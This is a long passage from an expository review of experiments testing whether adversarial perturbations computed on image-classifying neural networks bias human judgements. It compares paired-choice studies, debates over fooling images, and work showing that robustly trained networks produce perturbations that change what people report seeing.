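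The 2023 paper raises three objections to this result. With only two buttons, an error doesn't show that a cat looked like a dog, because the cat may just have looked less like a cat. The perturbations were also much larger than those that machine-learning researchers normally use. And the upright perturbation might hide the parts of the picture that people need to recognize the animal.

This last point is the obstruction objection, and it concerns a weakness in the flipped control. Suppose the perturbation scrambles a cat's ears and whiskers. The viewer loses the best evidence for "cat" and makes more mistakes, without seeing anything like a dog. Turning the perturbation upside down keeps the amount of disturbance the same, but it may now scramble the sofa instead, which doesn't make the cat harder to recognize. An attack would plausibly disrupt the cat's features, because weakening the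 evidence for "cat" is one way to raise a network's probability for "dog".

To test this, the team gave 50 people online the cat-and-dog task with no time limit. They got 13.5% of the adversarial pictures wrong, against 8.9% of the flipped ones. Extra time doesn't help people see details that the perturbation has covered up, so obstruction would produce a gap even with unlimited viewing, and Veerabadran and colleagues accept that it may account for some of the original effect. The 4.6-point gap is within the 4 to 9 points measured under time pressure, although the comparison is loose because the participants and setting differed. But the same gap would appear if the perturbation actually pulled people towards "dog" and the pull lasted beyond a brief look, so the control doesn't show that obstruction was at work.

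An error rate of 8.9% is also high for people telling cats from dogs with no time limit. Some of them may not have been concentrating, or perhaps a perturbation this strong makes some pictures hard to recognize whether the perturbation is upright or upside down.

The forced-mistake condition from 2018 is better evidence that obstruction isn't the full explanation. Covering parts of an aeroplane doesn't make it look more like a dog than a cat, so obstruction can explain extra errors but not a preference for the targeted wrong answer. That condition couldn't show whether the preference remains when the perturbation is faint and people have time to look.

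### Two versions of one photograph

For their next three experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues reduced ε to between 2 and 16 and removed the time limit. They showed people two versions of the same photograph side by side and, instead of asking them to name the object, asked questions such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" The two versions differ only in their perturbations, so people can't choose based on the object itself.

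The pair stayed on the screen until the viewer chose. People took part online, on computers rather than phones. The team asked them to use their own perceptual judgement and told them that their answers would be compared with a machine's. Each person completed 104 trials, including eight with an obvious answer, such as a clean photograph of a dog next to one of a cat. If someone failed one of these eight (two in Experiment 4), the program ended the session and discarded the data.

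Because people sit at different distances from different screens, the team also made the perturbations less sensitive to viewing conditions. At every step of the attack, they randomly rotated the picture by up to 30 degrees, shrank it to as little as half its size and shifted it by up to a quarter of its width. The attack had to raise the target's probability on average over such changes. This time the attack used six networks.

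The experiments used different pairs of versions. The last column gives the 95% confidence interval for how far people's choices exceeded 50% in the direction the networks predicted, averaged over the four perturbation sizes.

| Experiment | Photograph, for example | The two versions | People | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A cat | One perturbed to be more cat-like, one less | 389 | 3 to 5 points |
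| 3 | An omelette | One perturbed towards "cat", one with the same perturbation mirrored left to right | 396 | 5 to 7 points |
| 4 | An omelette | One perturbed towards "cat", one towards "truck" | 389 | 5 to 7 points |

The question in Experiment 2 is the most natural, since people can sensibly say which of two cat pictures looks more like a cat. But a perturbation could make the cat look more cat-like by sharpening the picture, or less cat-like by blurring it. People might then be choosing the clearer photograph, and their choices would be weak evidence that they see cat-like features in the perturbation.

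In Experiment 3, both versions carry the same perturbation, but one has it mirrored left to right. The 2018 team had flipped its perturbations top to bottom. Mirroring left to right is a stricter control, because the left and right halves of a photograph usually resemble each other more than the top and bottom do. However, two perturbations of equal strength can still differ in how visible they are in a picture, and people did find the unmirrored versions more distorted. If they took "cat-like" to mean "odd-looking", they would choose those versions because of the distortion. The later team ran a separate control and concluded that people were not basing their choices on perceived distortion.

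Experiment 4 removes both problems by changing the question. From the same kind of pair, people chose the more cat-like omelette in some blocks of trials and the more truck-like one in others. Somebody who always picks the sharper or stranger picture will pick the same omelette under both questions. That choice matches the networks under one question but not the other, so it averages out to 50%. To score above 50%, a viewer has to respond to the class named in the question. Nothing in the 2018 study isolates this response as cleanly. The drawback is that the question is close to nonsense, and people may have interpreted it in different ways.

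The bias was reliable for every class or pair of classes in all three experiments, and it grew with ε. Veerabadran and colleagues found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the result, or that it depended on conspicuous perturbations such as texture in a plain sky. When they shuffled the data, the effects disappeared. People shown single pictures and asked what the object was made few mistakes even at ε = 16, so the perturbations rarely made them mistake one object for another.

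### A small effect on people and a large one on networks

At ε = 2, people in Experiment 4 chose in line with the perturbation on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that was not used to make the perturbations. If the perturbation determined some choices and the rest were guesses, it determined 4% of people's choices and about 71% of the network's.

Larger perturbations swayed people more. If the average effect over the four sizes is about 6 points above chance and the effect at ε = 2 is 2 points, the other three sizes must average a little over 7. Even at those sizes, people went against the networks' prediction on more than 40% of trials on average.

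*Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Their individual scores wouldn't have revealed the influence either. Each person had 96 trials that counted, or about 24 at each perturbation size if the team divided them evenly. With so few trials, guessing alone would scatter scores by around 10 percentage points above or below 50%. For the same reason, the average at ε = 2 can't show whether everyone leans slightly towards the target or a minority leans strongly.

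People and networks also agreed only weakly on which pictures produced the strongest bias. For each pair of pictures, the team compared the strength of people's bias with that of a network that had not been used to make the perturbations. The rank correlations were 0.13, 0.29 and 0.18 in Experiments 2, 3 and 4. These are positive and statistically reliable, but a pair's effect on the network is still a poor predictor of its effect on people.

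Veerabadran and colleagues offer several reasons for the gap. A minor one is that people sometimes stop paying attention, which pulls their score towards 50%. They think the main reasons lie in how the networks of the time differed from people:

- Their training pictures were a poor substitute for the variety of things people see.
- They learned only to classify, whereas people use vision for many purposes.
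- At best they represented objects and depth only implicitly.
- Most had no recurrent connections.

Earlier work had found that changing networks in any of these directions helps them resist attacks. That makes the reasons plausible, but the team didn't test whether any of them explains why people are so much harder to sway.

Even so, the 2023 results change one conclusion from 2018. Elsayed and colleagues had written that their pictures fooled people under time pressure but not people with unlimited time, and took this as a hint that feedback in the brain protects against such attacks. The later experiments show some influence even without time pressure, which is also the condition that matters for the misuse both teams warned about. Feedback may still weaken the influence, but it evidently doesn't remove it.

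### Self-attention, convolution and edges

All the networks in the 2018 attack were convolutional. A convolutional network, a design inspired by the visual systems of animals, slides small filters across the picture, so its early layers respond to one small area at a time. Researchers first developed self-attention networks for language, and the visual system did not inspire their design. These networks cut the picture into patches and let every patch draw on information from all the others. If people respond to perturbations because convolutional networks are built a little like brains, perturbations from self-attention networks should affect people less.

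Veerabadran and colleagues trained convolutional and self-attention networks on the same pictures until both kinds classified about 86% of ImageNet photographs correctly, then repeated Experiment 4 with perturbations from each kind. People's choices agreed with the convolutional networks 51.5% of the time and with the self-attention networks 52.5% of the time. Both figures were reliably above chance, and the difference between them was not quite significant (p = 0.062). Both biases were smaller than those in the original Experiment 4, perhaps because each attack used two networks instead of six.

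In Experiment 5, the team compared the two kinds of network directly. They perturbed the same photograph towards the same class twice, once with each kind of network, at ε = 16, and asked 396 people which version looked more like that class. The participants more often chose the version from the self-attention networks, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 13 percentage points for the effect.

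The perturbations from the self-attention networks looked more structured than those from the convolutional networks and tended to follow the edges of objects in the photograph. An automatic edge detector also found more edges in them. People were somewhat more likely to prefer whichever version had more edges in its perturbation, with a rank correlation of 0.16. The extra edges fit other evidence that self-attention networks rely more on shape and less on texture. When a picture combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, the self-attention networks in this study went by shape 46.9% of the time and the convolutional ones 41.7%.

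Elsayed and colleagues had noticed something similar by eye in 2018. Their perturbations seemed to break up some edges, strengthen others, alter textures, and use dark areas, where a change of a given size is easier to see.

Experiment 5 doesn't establish that self-attention networks represent pictures more as people do, because it doesn't cancel out viewers' unrelated preferences as Experiment 4 did. Both versions of a picture aim at the same class and the question doesn't change, so a viewer who favours crisper lines would give the same answers as one who finds that picture more cat-like. The team ruled out overall differences in brightness and contrast, but not this preference. In the repeat of Experiment 4, where it would cancel out, the advantage of self-attention shrank to a single percentage point, which may be due to chance.

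### Why would a network's perturbation work on a person?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to the higher-order statistics of natural images. The simplest statistics of a picture are its average brightness and contrast. Second-order statistics describe relations between pairs of pixels, such as how quickly brightness tends to change with distance. Higher-order statistics involve many pixels, such as the arrangement of pixels in a long contour or a patch of fur. Networks learn thousands of these regularities from their training pictures because the regularities help predict the class. On this account people use them too, though the visible object nearly always influences people more.

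Several results fit this explanation. Mirroring a perturbation changes how it lines up with the photograph but not its own statistics, yet people could tell the two versions apart in the way the networks predicted. Perturbations made with two very different network designs both swayed people, so resemblance to the brain's anatomy can't be the main reason. Consistent with this, the 2023 team could not detect a reliably stronger bias in people when it used the blurring layer. Elsayed and colleagues had suspected in 2018 that the layer was important for transfer to people, but they had judged this by looking at versions of one picture of a cat.

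However, this argument works by elimination. A difference in the networks' design didn't matter much, so the remaining explanation is the kind of picture they all learned from, which shows scenes like those people see. Neither team tested this directly by changing the statistics of the training pictures and checking whether the resulting perturbations influenced people less. The explanation is also very broad, since almost anything that distinguishes a cat from a truck is a higher-order statistic of some kind. Edges are the only candidate the team measured, and they correlated weakly with people's choices.

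Later work suggests that the shared sensitivity covers only a small part of what changes a network's output. In *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) began with 14 networks whose internal activity predicts brain scans. From each they built a model of how strongly a picture activates brain areas that respond most to faces, bodies or scenes. They then computed a faint perturbation that changed one model's prediction as much as possible, and applied it to the others. A perturbation computed for one standard network's model had little effect on another's. The directions in which each model was most sensitive were almost perpendicular to one another.

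That seems to clash with the success of the attacks on people, but a difference in methods may explain it. McNeal and Ratan Murty took one step along the gradient of one network, so their perturbations reflected whatever that network was most sensitive to, including its peculiarities. The two earlier teams took many steps against six or ten networks together, which suppresses each network's peculiarities and keeps what the networks share. If the shared part is small, perturbations built on one network should transfer badly, while those built on several should transfer a little, even to people. Perturbations from robust networks transferred better in the 2025 study, but McNeal and Ratan Murty didn't show any of their pictures to people or record new brain scans.

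Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) describe a related mismatch in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. Networks that predict the responses of visual neurons with high accuracy can still vary dramatically in how well the pictures made with them control those neurons. So matching the brain on ordinary photographs doesn't guarantee that a network's perturbations will work on a brain.

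Reznik and colleagues add that successful transfer doesn't show that people and networks draw the same boundaries between classes, because a partial match would be enough for transfer. They generated 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two networks' answers, with no time limit. To avoid judging networks only on pictures designed to fool them, they also tested 17 other robust networks not used to make the pictures. These agreed with an individual person's choice 67.3% of the time on average, well above the 50% expected by chance but well below the 81.3% rate at which people agreed with one another, so the networks' boundaries matched people's only in part.

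### Replications and extensions since 2023

No independent group appears to have published a direct replication of either study between 2024 and late 2026. Replication matters more for the 2023 results than for most, because a small flaw in the procedure could produce a shift of two percentage points, and the same team designed all the controls. The participants' answers are public, so others can at least check the analysis. The one formal correction, *Author Correction* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2024), fixed picture credits and added missing references but did not change the data or results.

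*Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) also uses networks to steer people's judgements. It uses images that lie on networks' boundaries between classes, both to study how people's judgements vary and to shift them. These images are uncertain from the start, whereas the earlier teams started from clear photographs.

*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) comes closest to a second test of people's mistakes, although it is mainly about how far robust networks can improve on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs in ten classes. The best network in the study misclassified 2,629 of 10,000 pictures under attack at ε = 8. Three members of the research team then classified those 2,629 pictures without a time limit, and averaged 25% lower accuracy on the attacked versions than on the originals. The researchers judged 727 of the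 attacked pictures invalid, meaning that they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of these, most of the viewers made the same wrong choice as the network.

That effect is far larger than either earlier team found, with perturbations a quarter the size of those used in 2018. But the viewers were three researchers who knew about the attack, and they saw the attacked pictures before the originals, so practice may have improved their accuracy on the originals. They also saw only pictures that had already fooled a strong network. The experiment had no flipped perturbations for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from obstruction, although obstruction alone would not lead people and the network to agree on the same wrong class.

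## Are people seeing what the network sees, or guessing its answer?

When a person gives a picture the same label as a network, they may see the named object in it, or they may see nothing in particular and work out which of the available labels fits best. Someone who has to choose between "bagel" and "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob will probably pick "bagel" without seeing a bagel.

Most of the debate over this question concerns fooling images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune made the best-known set in 2015 with an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes to many patterns and keeps those that the network scores highest for a chosen class. One version of the algorithm produces regular shapes, such as repeated stripes. Another changes the pixels directly and produces something like coloured television static.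 The researchers wrote that they could produce images "totally unrecognizable to human eyes", but did not test people on them.

### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) recruited 1,800 people for eight online experiments. They told participants about a machine that names what is in a picture and sometimes gives surprising answers. In all but one experiment, they asked participants to guess the machine's answer.

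Other researchers had made all the images to fool networks of the time, without human viewers in mind. The images included 48 patterns and eight images of static from the 2015 work, 100 handwritten digits with enough altered pixels to make a network misread them, and 22 photographs with a perturbation confined to one corner. There were also 106 computer-rendered objects, such as an orange with a surface texture that made a network label it "power drill". People saw each object from three angles.

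The table gives two measures of agreement. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who matched the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the published data to calculate the other measure, the average share of answers that matched the network's.

| Images | What people chose between | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
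|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns | The network's label and a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns | The network's first and second choices | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns | 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns | 48 labels, with the question "What is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static | Eight images, to match a given label | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Digits | The nine other digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
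| Photographs | The network's label and a random one | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Rendered objects | The network's label and a random one | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement was above chance in every experiment. It was high for the photographs partly because the altered corner sometimes looked like a miniature picture of the target.

Zhou and Firestone used the second row to argue that people notice more than colour. For a round golden blob, the network's second choice after "bagel" was "pretzel", which is also golden and curved, yet people tended to prefer the network's first choice. They also found that asking "What is this?" instead of asking about a machine made almost no difference, and concluded that people's answers reflected a more general agreement with the network. But someone who picks the best-fitting label would answer both questions the same way, so this comparison can't show whether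 people saw what the network saw or guessed its answer.

Zhou and Firestone did not think that people truly recognised most of the images. They distinguished between looking like something and appearing to be that thing. A cloud, for example, can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one. A network that must always return a label can't make this distinction. They suggested that both the people and the network may only have been choosing the closest label.

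### How a few easy images can raise the average

With 48 images and 48 labels, a person who guesses blindly gets one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as above chance, plus half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues worked out how many blindfolded people would pass this test. The probability of exactly k matches is

P(k) = C(48, k) · (1/48)^k · (47/48)^(48−k)

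where C(48, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 48. This gives about 26% for two or more matches and 37% for exactly one, so about 45% of blindfolded people would count as agreeing with the network. The real figures of 88% and 90% are far above that, so the agreement was not luck. But they don't show how much people agreed, and none of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half the images.

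Agreement also varied greatly from image to image. When people answered "What is this?", the network's label ranked tenth in popularity on average, and another label was the most popular for 79% of the images. According to Dujmović and colleagues, a majority chose the network's label for only one image, which the network labelled "chainlink fence" and which plainly looks like one. Zhou and Firestone had pointed out that when people guessed the machine's answer, the network's label was among the five most popular for 63% of the images, compared with 10.4% expected by chance. These results are compatible if the network's label often fits fairly well but seldom fits best.

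Suppose that people choose the network's label half the time on eight easy images and guess blindly on the other 40. The expected number of matches per person is then

8 × 0.5 + 40 × 1/48 ≈ 4.83

That is 10.1% of the 48 images, nearly five times the chance rate and almost exactly the average in the real experiments. About 99% of these imaginary people would also count as above chance, even though they have no idea about five of every six images.

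The real agreement was spread across more images than in this example. In the example, about 28 images would score above chance, eight because they are easy and the rest by luck. In the "What is this?" experiment, 39 did, and Dujmović and colleagues count 27 as reliably above chance. Many images therefore gave people some useful information, but usually not much.

Dujmović and colleagues think that most of this information came from superficial features. Repeating rectangles fit "computer keyboard", but also other things. A viewer who notices them can rule out "monarch butterfly" and guess among the remaining labels. This educated-guess objection explains how people can beat chance without seeing the object that the network's label names.

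*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, which a researcher posted online in April of that year, describes another problem, this time with the digit images. People chose "8" far more often than any other digit, whatever the network's answer had been, and the post concludes that most of them just classified everything as an 8. If the network's wrong answers were spread evenly over the digits, this habit alone can't explain an above-chance average, because always choosing "8" would do no better than guessing. But it does mean that people's answers partly reflect a preference for "8".

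The post also notes that the static images stayed on the screen from trial to trial, so people could rule out the ones they had already used. Agreement rose from about a quarter of answers on the first trial to about 35% on the last, which Zhou and Firestone attributed to practice. Elimination can't be the whole explanation for the agreement, since agreement on the first trial was already about twice the chance rate.

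### Changing the labels, the images and the attack

Dujmović and colleagues ran five experiments with 200 people in each. They first changed the labels people could choose from, because a random label is often easy to dismiss. One of the patterns contains a fluorescent orange curve, and a network labelled it "volcano" with over 99% confidence. Some people chose between "volcano" and three random labels, while others chose between "volcano" and three competing labels, "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", picked because those objects share that feature. Over ten such patterns, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time with random labels and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance was 25%. The patterns evidently helped people to narrow down the possibilities but not to settle on one object.

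The choice of image also mattered. The 2015 algorithm had produced five images for each class, and the team asked 100 people which of the five looked most and least like the object. Other people then labelled those images, with random labels as the alternatives. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the images that looked most like the object and below chance for those that looked least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. In one example that Dujmović and colleagues gave the paper's reviewers, 75% of people agreed with the label "tile roof" for one image and about 17% for another. If people and the network shared an idea of what a tile roof looks like, swapping the images should have made little difference.

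Agreement also depended on how the images were made. People chose from ten labels, so chance agreement was 10%. They agreed 26% of the time with networks trained on photographs. For images evolved against a network trained on handwritten digits, they agreed 13.5% of the time on patterns and 10.4% on static. People again had favourite answers, here "0" and "1". The averages also conceal large differences between images. In an earlier version of this experiment, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2019) reported in *Humans cannot decipher adversarial images*, agreement on ten patterns ranged from 5% to 59%.

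The team then made new static images with a gradient attack instead of an evolutionary algorithm. The attack changed random pixels until one of two standard networks, AlexNet or ResNet-18, gave the chosen class a probability above 99%. People saw three of these images at a time, with photographs of the target class for comparison, and were asked which contained the target. They did no better than chance, and agreement was not reliably above chance for any single image. People had done better with the evolved static images in 2019, perhaps because many of those had a small object-like patch near the centre.

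The last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks labeled the same way. Such images can't depend on one network's peculiarities, so they should be the most likely to work on people. People's agreement with the networks was again above chance with random labels, but slightly below chance with competing ones. People agreed with one another more than with the networks, which suggests that the images reminded them of something, though usually not what the networks named.

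Zhou and Firestone had conjectured that people will tend to judge an attack's images to resemble the target if the attack is visible, works across systems, and fools a network that recognises ordinary pictures as well as people do. This result is consistent with their conjecture if "resemble" means looking more like the target than like a random object, but not if it means looking more like the target than like other objects with the same colours and curves.

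### Firestone's reply

Firestone reviewed the 2020 paper for the journal *eLife*, which published what are evidently his comments alongside the answers from Dujmović and colleagues. His main reply is that he and Zhou set out only to refute the claim that the images were totally unrecognisable. Agreement remained above chance in all eight experiments by the critics' own measure. He also reports that Nguyen wrote to him that calling the images totally unrecognisable "might have been an overstatement".

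Firestone is right on this narrow point. But the 2019 paper also described "surprisingly universal agreement" and claimed that people could appreciate deeper features of the images. The 2020 experiments are evidence against those stronger claims.

Firestone objected to the competing labels as well. The researchers had picked labels by eye to suit each pattern, so it is no surprise that other people found them suitable. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledged the problem and did not claim that agreement would be close to chance if people could choose from all 1,000 labels. Still, the network had to choose from all 1,000, including "lighter" and "table lamp", so it is reasonable to ask whether people can do the same.

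He accepted that people were at chance on the static images made by gradient attack. He argues that the human eye can't pick up the fine detail the network uses, so the failure need not mean that people and networks recognise objects differently. Dujmović and colleagues answer that networks also make mistakes when an object's colour or pose changes, and people can see those changes perfectly well. The limits of eyesight therefore can't explain every difference between people and networks, though they may still explain why people failed on the static images.

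Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives a broader defence of restricting people's answers. Someone free to answer might describe a fooling image as black, white and grey bars on a swirling background, but AlexNet has to return a label such as "crossword puzzle". Firestone argues that a fair comparison should put people under the same restriction. Lepori and Firestone (2020), in *Can you hear me now*, make a related argument, using adversarial speech to show that people's explicit reports can understate how much their perception has in common with a machine's.

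The network's 99% confidence is also weaker evidence than it sounds. A network of this kind first gives every label a score z, then converts the scores to probabilities with a function called softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential magnifies differences between scores. If one label scores 12 units more than each of the 999 others, its probability is 99.4%. High confidence therefore means that one label scored well above the others, and the pattern need not look much like the object. This makes the network's behaviour less strange, but it doesn't explain why people usually rank a different label first.

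### Do the same objections apply to perturbed photographs?

The objection about easily dismissed labels doesn't apply directly to the paired comparisons by Veerabadran and colleagues, in which people chose between two faintly perturbed versions of one photograph. Both versions show the same thing, such as an omelette, so neither is an obviously wrong answer. A habit like choosing "8" would not produce the result either, because changing the question from "cat" to "truck" cancels out any fixed preference. The team also found no sign that a few unusual pictures were responsible, and it reported average choices instead of only counting the people above chance. But those averages were only a few points above chance, so the objection that agreement can be reliable but weak also applies here.

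People were also less likely to be consciously working out the answer at ε = 2. Someone who sees red stripes on a fooling image can reason that they resemble the stitching on a baseball, but a change this small leaves very little to reason about, and people typically felt that they were choosing arbitrarily. Deliberate guessing is more plausible at ε = 16, especially as viewers had unlimited time and knew that the team would compare their answers with a machine's. Asking people to name the object, without mentioning machines, is a stricter test.

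The objection about superficial features does apply, because a perturbation towards "cat" might add a texture or curve that suits a cat better than a truck but would suit a fox equally well. People could respond to it without seeing anything specific to cats. Elsayed and colleagues' experiment with flashed photographs partly answers the objection, because it used closer pairs such as cats and dogs and still found a bias when neither answer was correct. But its perturbations were much stronger, and Dujmović and colleagues suggest that superficial features could explain that result too.

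The failure with static images also limits how far the results for photographs generalise. Dujmović and colleagues attacked one network at a time, starting from random pixels. Veerabadran and colleagues attacked several networks together, starting from photographs. The paired comparisons show that perturbations made by Veerabadran and colleagues' method can influence people, but other attacks may produce perturbations that don't. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could detect the target of a faint perturbation spread over a whole photograph, even in a forced choice. The later results suggest they were too pessimistic, although comparing two versions of a photograph is a more sensitive test than choosing a label for one.

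## Can a small perturbation make people see a different object?

In the paired comparisons, perturbations biased people's choices between two versions of an omelette, but hardly anyone mistook the omelette for something else. Another group, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), reported a much larger effect the same year in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They perturbed photographs of animals and showed each one for a fifth of a second. With the best perturbations, people named a different animal, chosen in advance by the researchers, in most of their answers. (The version for the NeurIPS machine learning conference is titled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.) The researchers computed these perturbations on robust networks, which was the decisive difference from earlier attacks.

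### What robust training changes

To train a standard network, researchers adjust its internal weights w until it gives a high probability to the right class y for each training picture x. Robust training adds an attacker. Before each adjustment, a short gradient attack alters the training pictures so that the network does as badly as possible, and the adjustment then improves the network's answers on the altered pictures. If L is the loss, −log of the probability given to the right class, and δ is the perturbation, the objective is

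minimise over w: average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε_train of L(x + δ, y) ]

Gaziv and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-50 on adversarial images, limiting the L2 size of the perturbations to 1, 3 or 10, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. For the limit of 3, the attack changed each picture in seven steps. Training one network took about eight days on four high-end graphics processors.

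A simplified example shows why this changes what perturbations look like. Suppose a faint pattern of light and dark dots is slightly stronger in photographs of cats than of dogs. The pattern has an L2 size of 1, and each photograph is scored by how much of the pattern it contains, so adding the pattern once raises the score by 1. If cats average +1 and dogs −1, with little variation, a standard network could tell them apart by this pattern alone. But an attacker with a limit of 3 can subtract the pattern three times, which takes a typical cat from +1 to −2 and makes it more dog-like than a typical dog. During robust training, the pattern is so often wrong that the network stops using it. A bolder pattern, such as the layout of pointed ears and a short muzzle, might average +10 for cats and −10 for dogs when scored the same way. The same attacker can only bring a typical cat down to +7, so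 this pattern stays useful.

The quickest way to change a standard network's answer is to add many faint patterns at once, which together look like noise. A robust network hardly responds to faint patterns, so an attack on it adds or removes bolder ones, and people can often recognise parts of animals in the perturbation. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) regard it as the key to making perturbations that people can interpret.

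Real networks combine patterns in more complicated ways, but later work supports the general idea. McNeal and Ratan Murty found in 2025 that perturbations from robust networks changed pictures in meaningful ways. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) tested pictures altered as far as possible without changing a network's response. To people, the pictures made with robust networks looked different from those made with standard ones. When other networks classified the pictures, all of the robust networks but only some of the standard ones had accuracy that closely followed people's.

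### Nine categories and a fifth of a second

To perturb a photograph x towards a target class t, Gaziv and colleagues repeated the projected gradient step:

δ ← Proj_ε( δ − η · gradient of L(x + δ, t) )

Here η is the step size. The projection leaves δ unchanged if its L2 size is at most ε, and otherwise shrinks it to size ε. For an untargeted perturbation, the minus sign becomes a plus and the true class replaces t, so each step lowers the probability of the true class. Unlike the attacks in the 2018 and 2023 bias experiments, this one limits only the total change, so it can make large changes in a few places, for example to draw an eye, and leave the rest of the picture almost untouched.

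The team recruited 119 people online. Participants saw each picture for 200 ms in the centre of the screen, then a blank screen for 200 ms, without a mask. Nine buttons then appeared in a ring: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The buttons changed places on every trial, and people could take as long as they liked to answer. A session had 100 main trials, plus some unperturbed photographs and some pictures of a circle or triangle to check attention.

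Mistakes on the circles and triangles gave an estimate of each person's lapse rate γ, the proportion of trials on which that person pressed a button at random. The team corrected the observed rate p̂ of any answer accordingly:

p = (p̂ − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The correction for lapses can't have produced the results, because the average lapse rate was 4.9%, and a corrected rate of 60% corresponds to about 57.6% of the actual answers.

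With untargeted perturbations of L2 size 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. With targeted perturbations of the same size, 60% named the chosen target, against 11% for pure guessing. Ordinary mistakes would produce the target even less often, since people were wrong on only 11.6% of unperturbed photographs, or about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong answers. The targeted rate is lower than the untargeted rate presumably because an untargeted attack can change the image toward whichever wrong category is nearest, while a targeted one may have to make a dog look like a crab.

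The starting picture did not need to come from the collection used to train the networks, and did not even need to show anything.

| Starting picture | Answers naming the chosen target |
|---|---|
| Photographs of the nine categories from ImageNet | 60% |
| Pictures of the same categories from a different distribution | 51% |
| Arbitrary photographs from the internet and social media | 55% |
| Random noise | 70% |

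Starting from noise may work best because noise contains no animal to compete with the target. For some targets, though, the results were not convincing pictures. The team also aimed at nine new animals, including koala, octopus and zebra, by changing each photograph so that the network's internal response to it moved towards the average response to 60 pictures of the new animal. This also worked, but less well. Perturbations that aimed at two categories at once, such as frog and bird, often produced blends in which people could recognise both.

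Perturbations from the robust network trained with a limit of 3 disrupted people's answers most. Those from the network trained with a limit of 1 were clearly weaker, and those from the network trained with a limit of 10 had to be larger to have the same effect. Perturbations from the standard ResNet-50 had no targeted effect on people, and untargeted ones had very little effect.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust network, which had the same design and training but a different random start. To be disrupted as much as this network, people typically needed a perturbation about twice as large. The gap was much larger for standard networks, where tiny perturbations that ruined a second network's answers left people almost unaffected. Robust training therefore closed much of the gap, partly by making the networks less sensitive and partly by producing perturbations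 to which people are more sensitive.

Viewing time made little difference. The team repeated part of the untargeted test at L2 = 20 with exposures from 17 to 800 ms. Between 100 and 800 ms, people's error rates stayed about the same, so the errors can't depend on cutting feedback short. At shorter exposures the rates rose modestly or not at all, but those results are less informative because no mask followed the pictures. The team did not report this comparison for targeted perturbations or for the full perturbation size, L2 = 30.

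### How large is 30?

A colour picture 224 pixels on a side has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 size of 30, spread evenly, changes each value by

30 / 388 ≈ 0.077, or 0.077 × 255 ≈ 20 levels out of 255

More exactly, 20 levels is the root mean square change, whichever way the perturbation distributes it. Converting from ε gives an upper limit, because ε allows every value to change by that much but does not require it:

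L2 ≤ (ε / 255) × 388

The smallest perturbations in the 2023 paired comparisons had ε = 2, for which the limit is about 3. Gaziv and colleagues obtained their main results at a size of about 30. The 2018 experiment used ε = 32, for which the limit is 48.7. So the perturbations Gaziv and colleagues used, which changed most people's answers, could be smaller than those in the 2018 experiment, which came from standard networks and had only a modest effect even under time pressure.

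People don't notice much smaller changes. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, showed people two pictures in quick succession and asked whether they were identical. When the change had an L2 size of 1, people were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. McNeal and Ratan Murty's pilot viewers couldn't detect changes of size 5, which is also an L2 size, not a limit on each pixel. The table puts these sizes on one scale for a 224-by-224-pixel picture.

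| L2 size | Root mean square change, in levels out of 255 | What has this size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | A perturbation that people could not detect |
| 1.7 | 1.1 | Turning one pixel from black to white |
| 3 | 2 | The most that ε = 2 allows |
| 30 | 20 | The main results of Gaziv and colleagues |
| 49 | 32 | The most that ε = 32 allows |
| About 130 | About 85 | The typical distance between two photographs |
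| 388 | 255 | A black picture against a white one |

Perturbations of L2 size 30 are therefore less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs. Blending a photograph with one from the target category at the same L2 size, which leaves a faint ghost of the second picture, did not make people choose the target more often. Random noise of this size barely reduced accuracy. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people were wrong 13.4% of the time with the noise and 11.6% without it.

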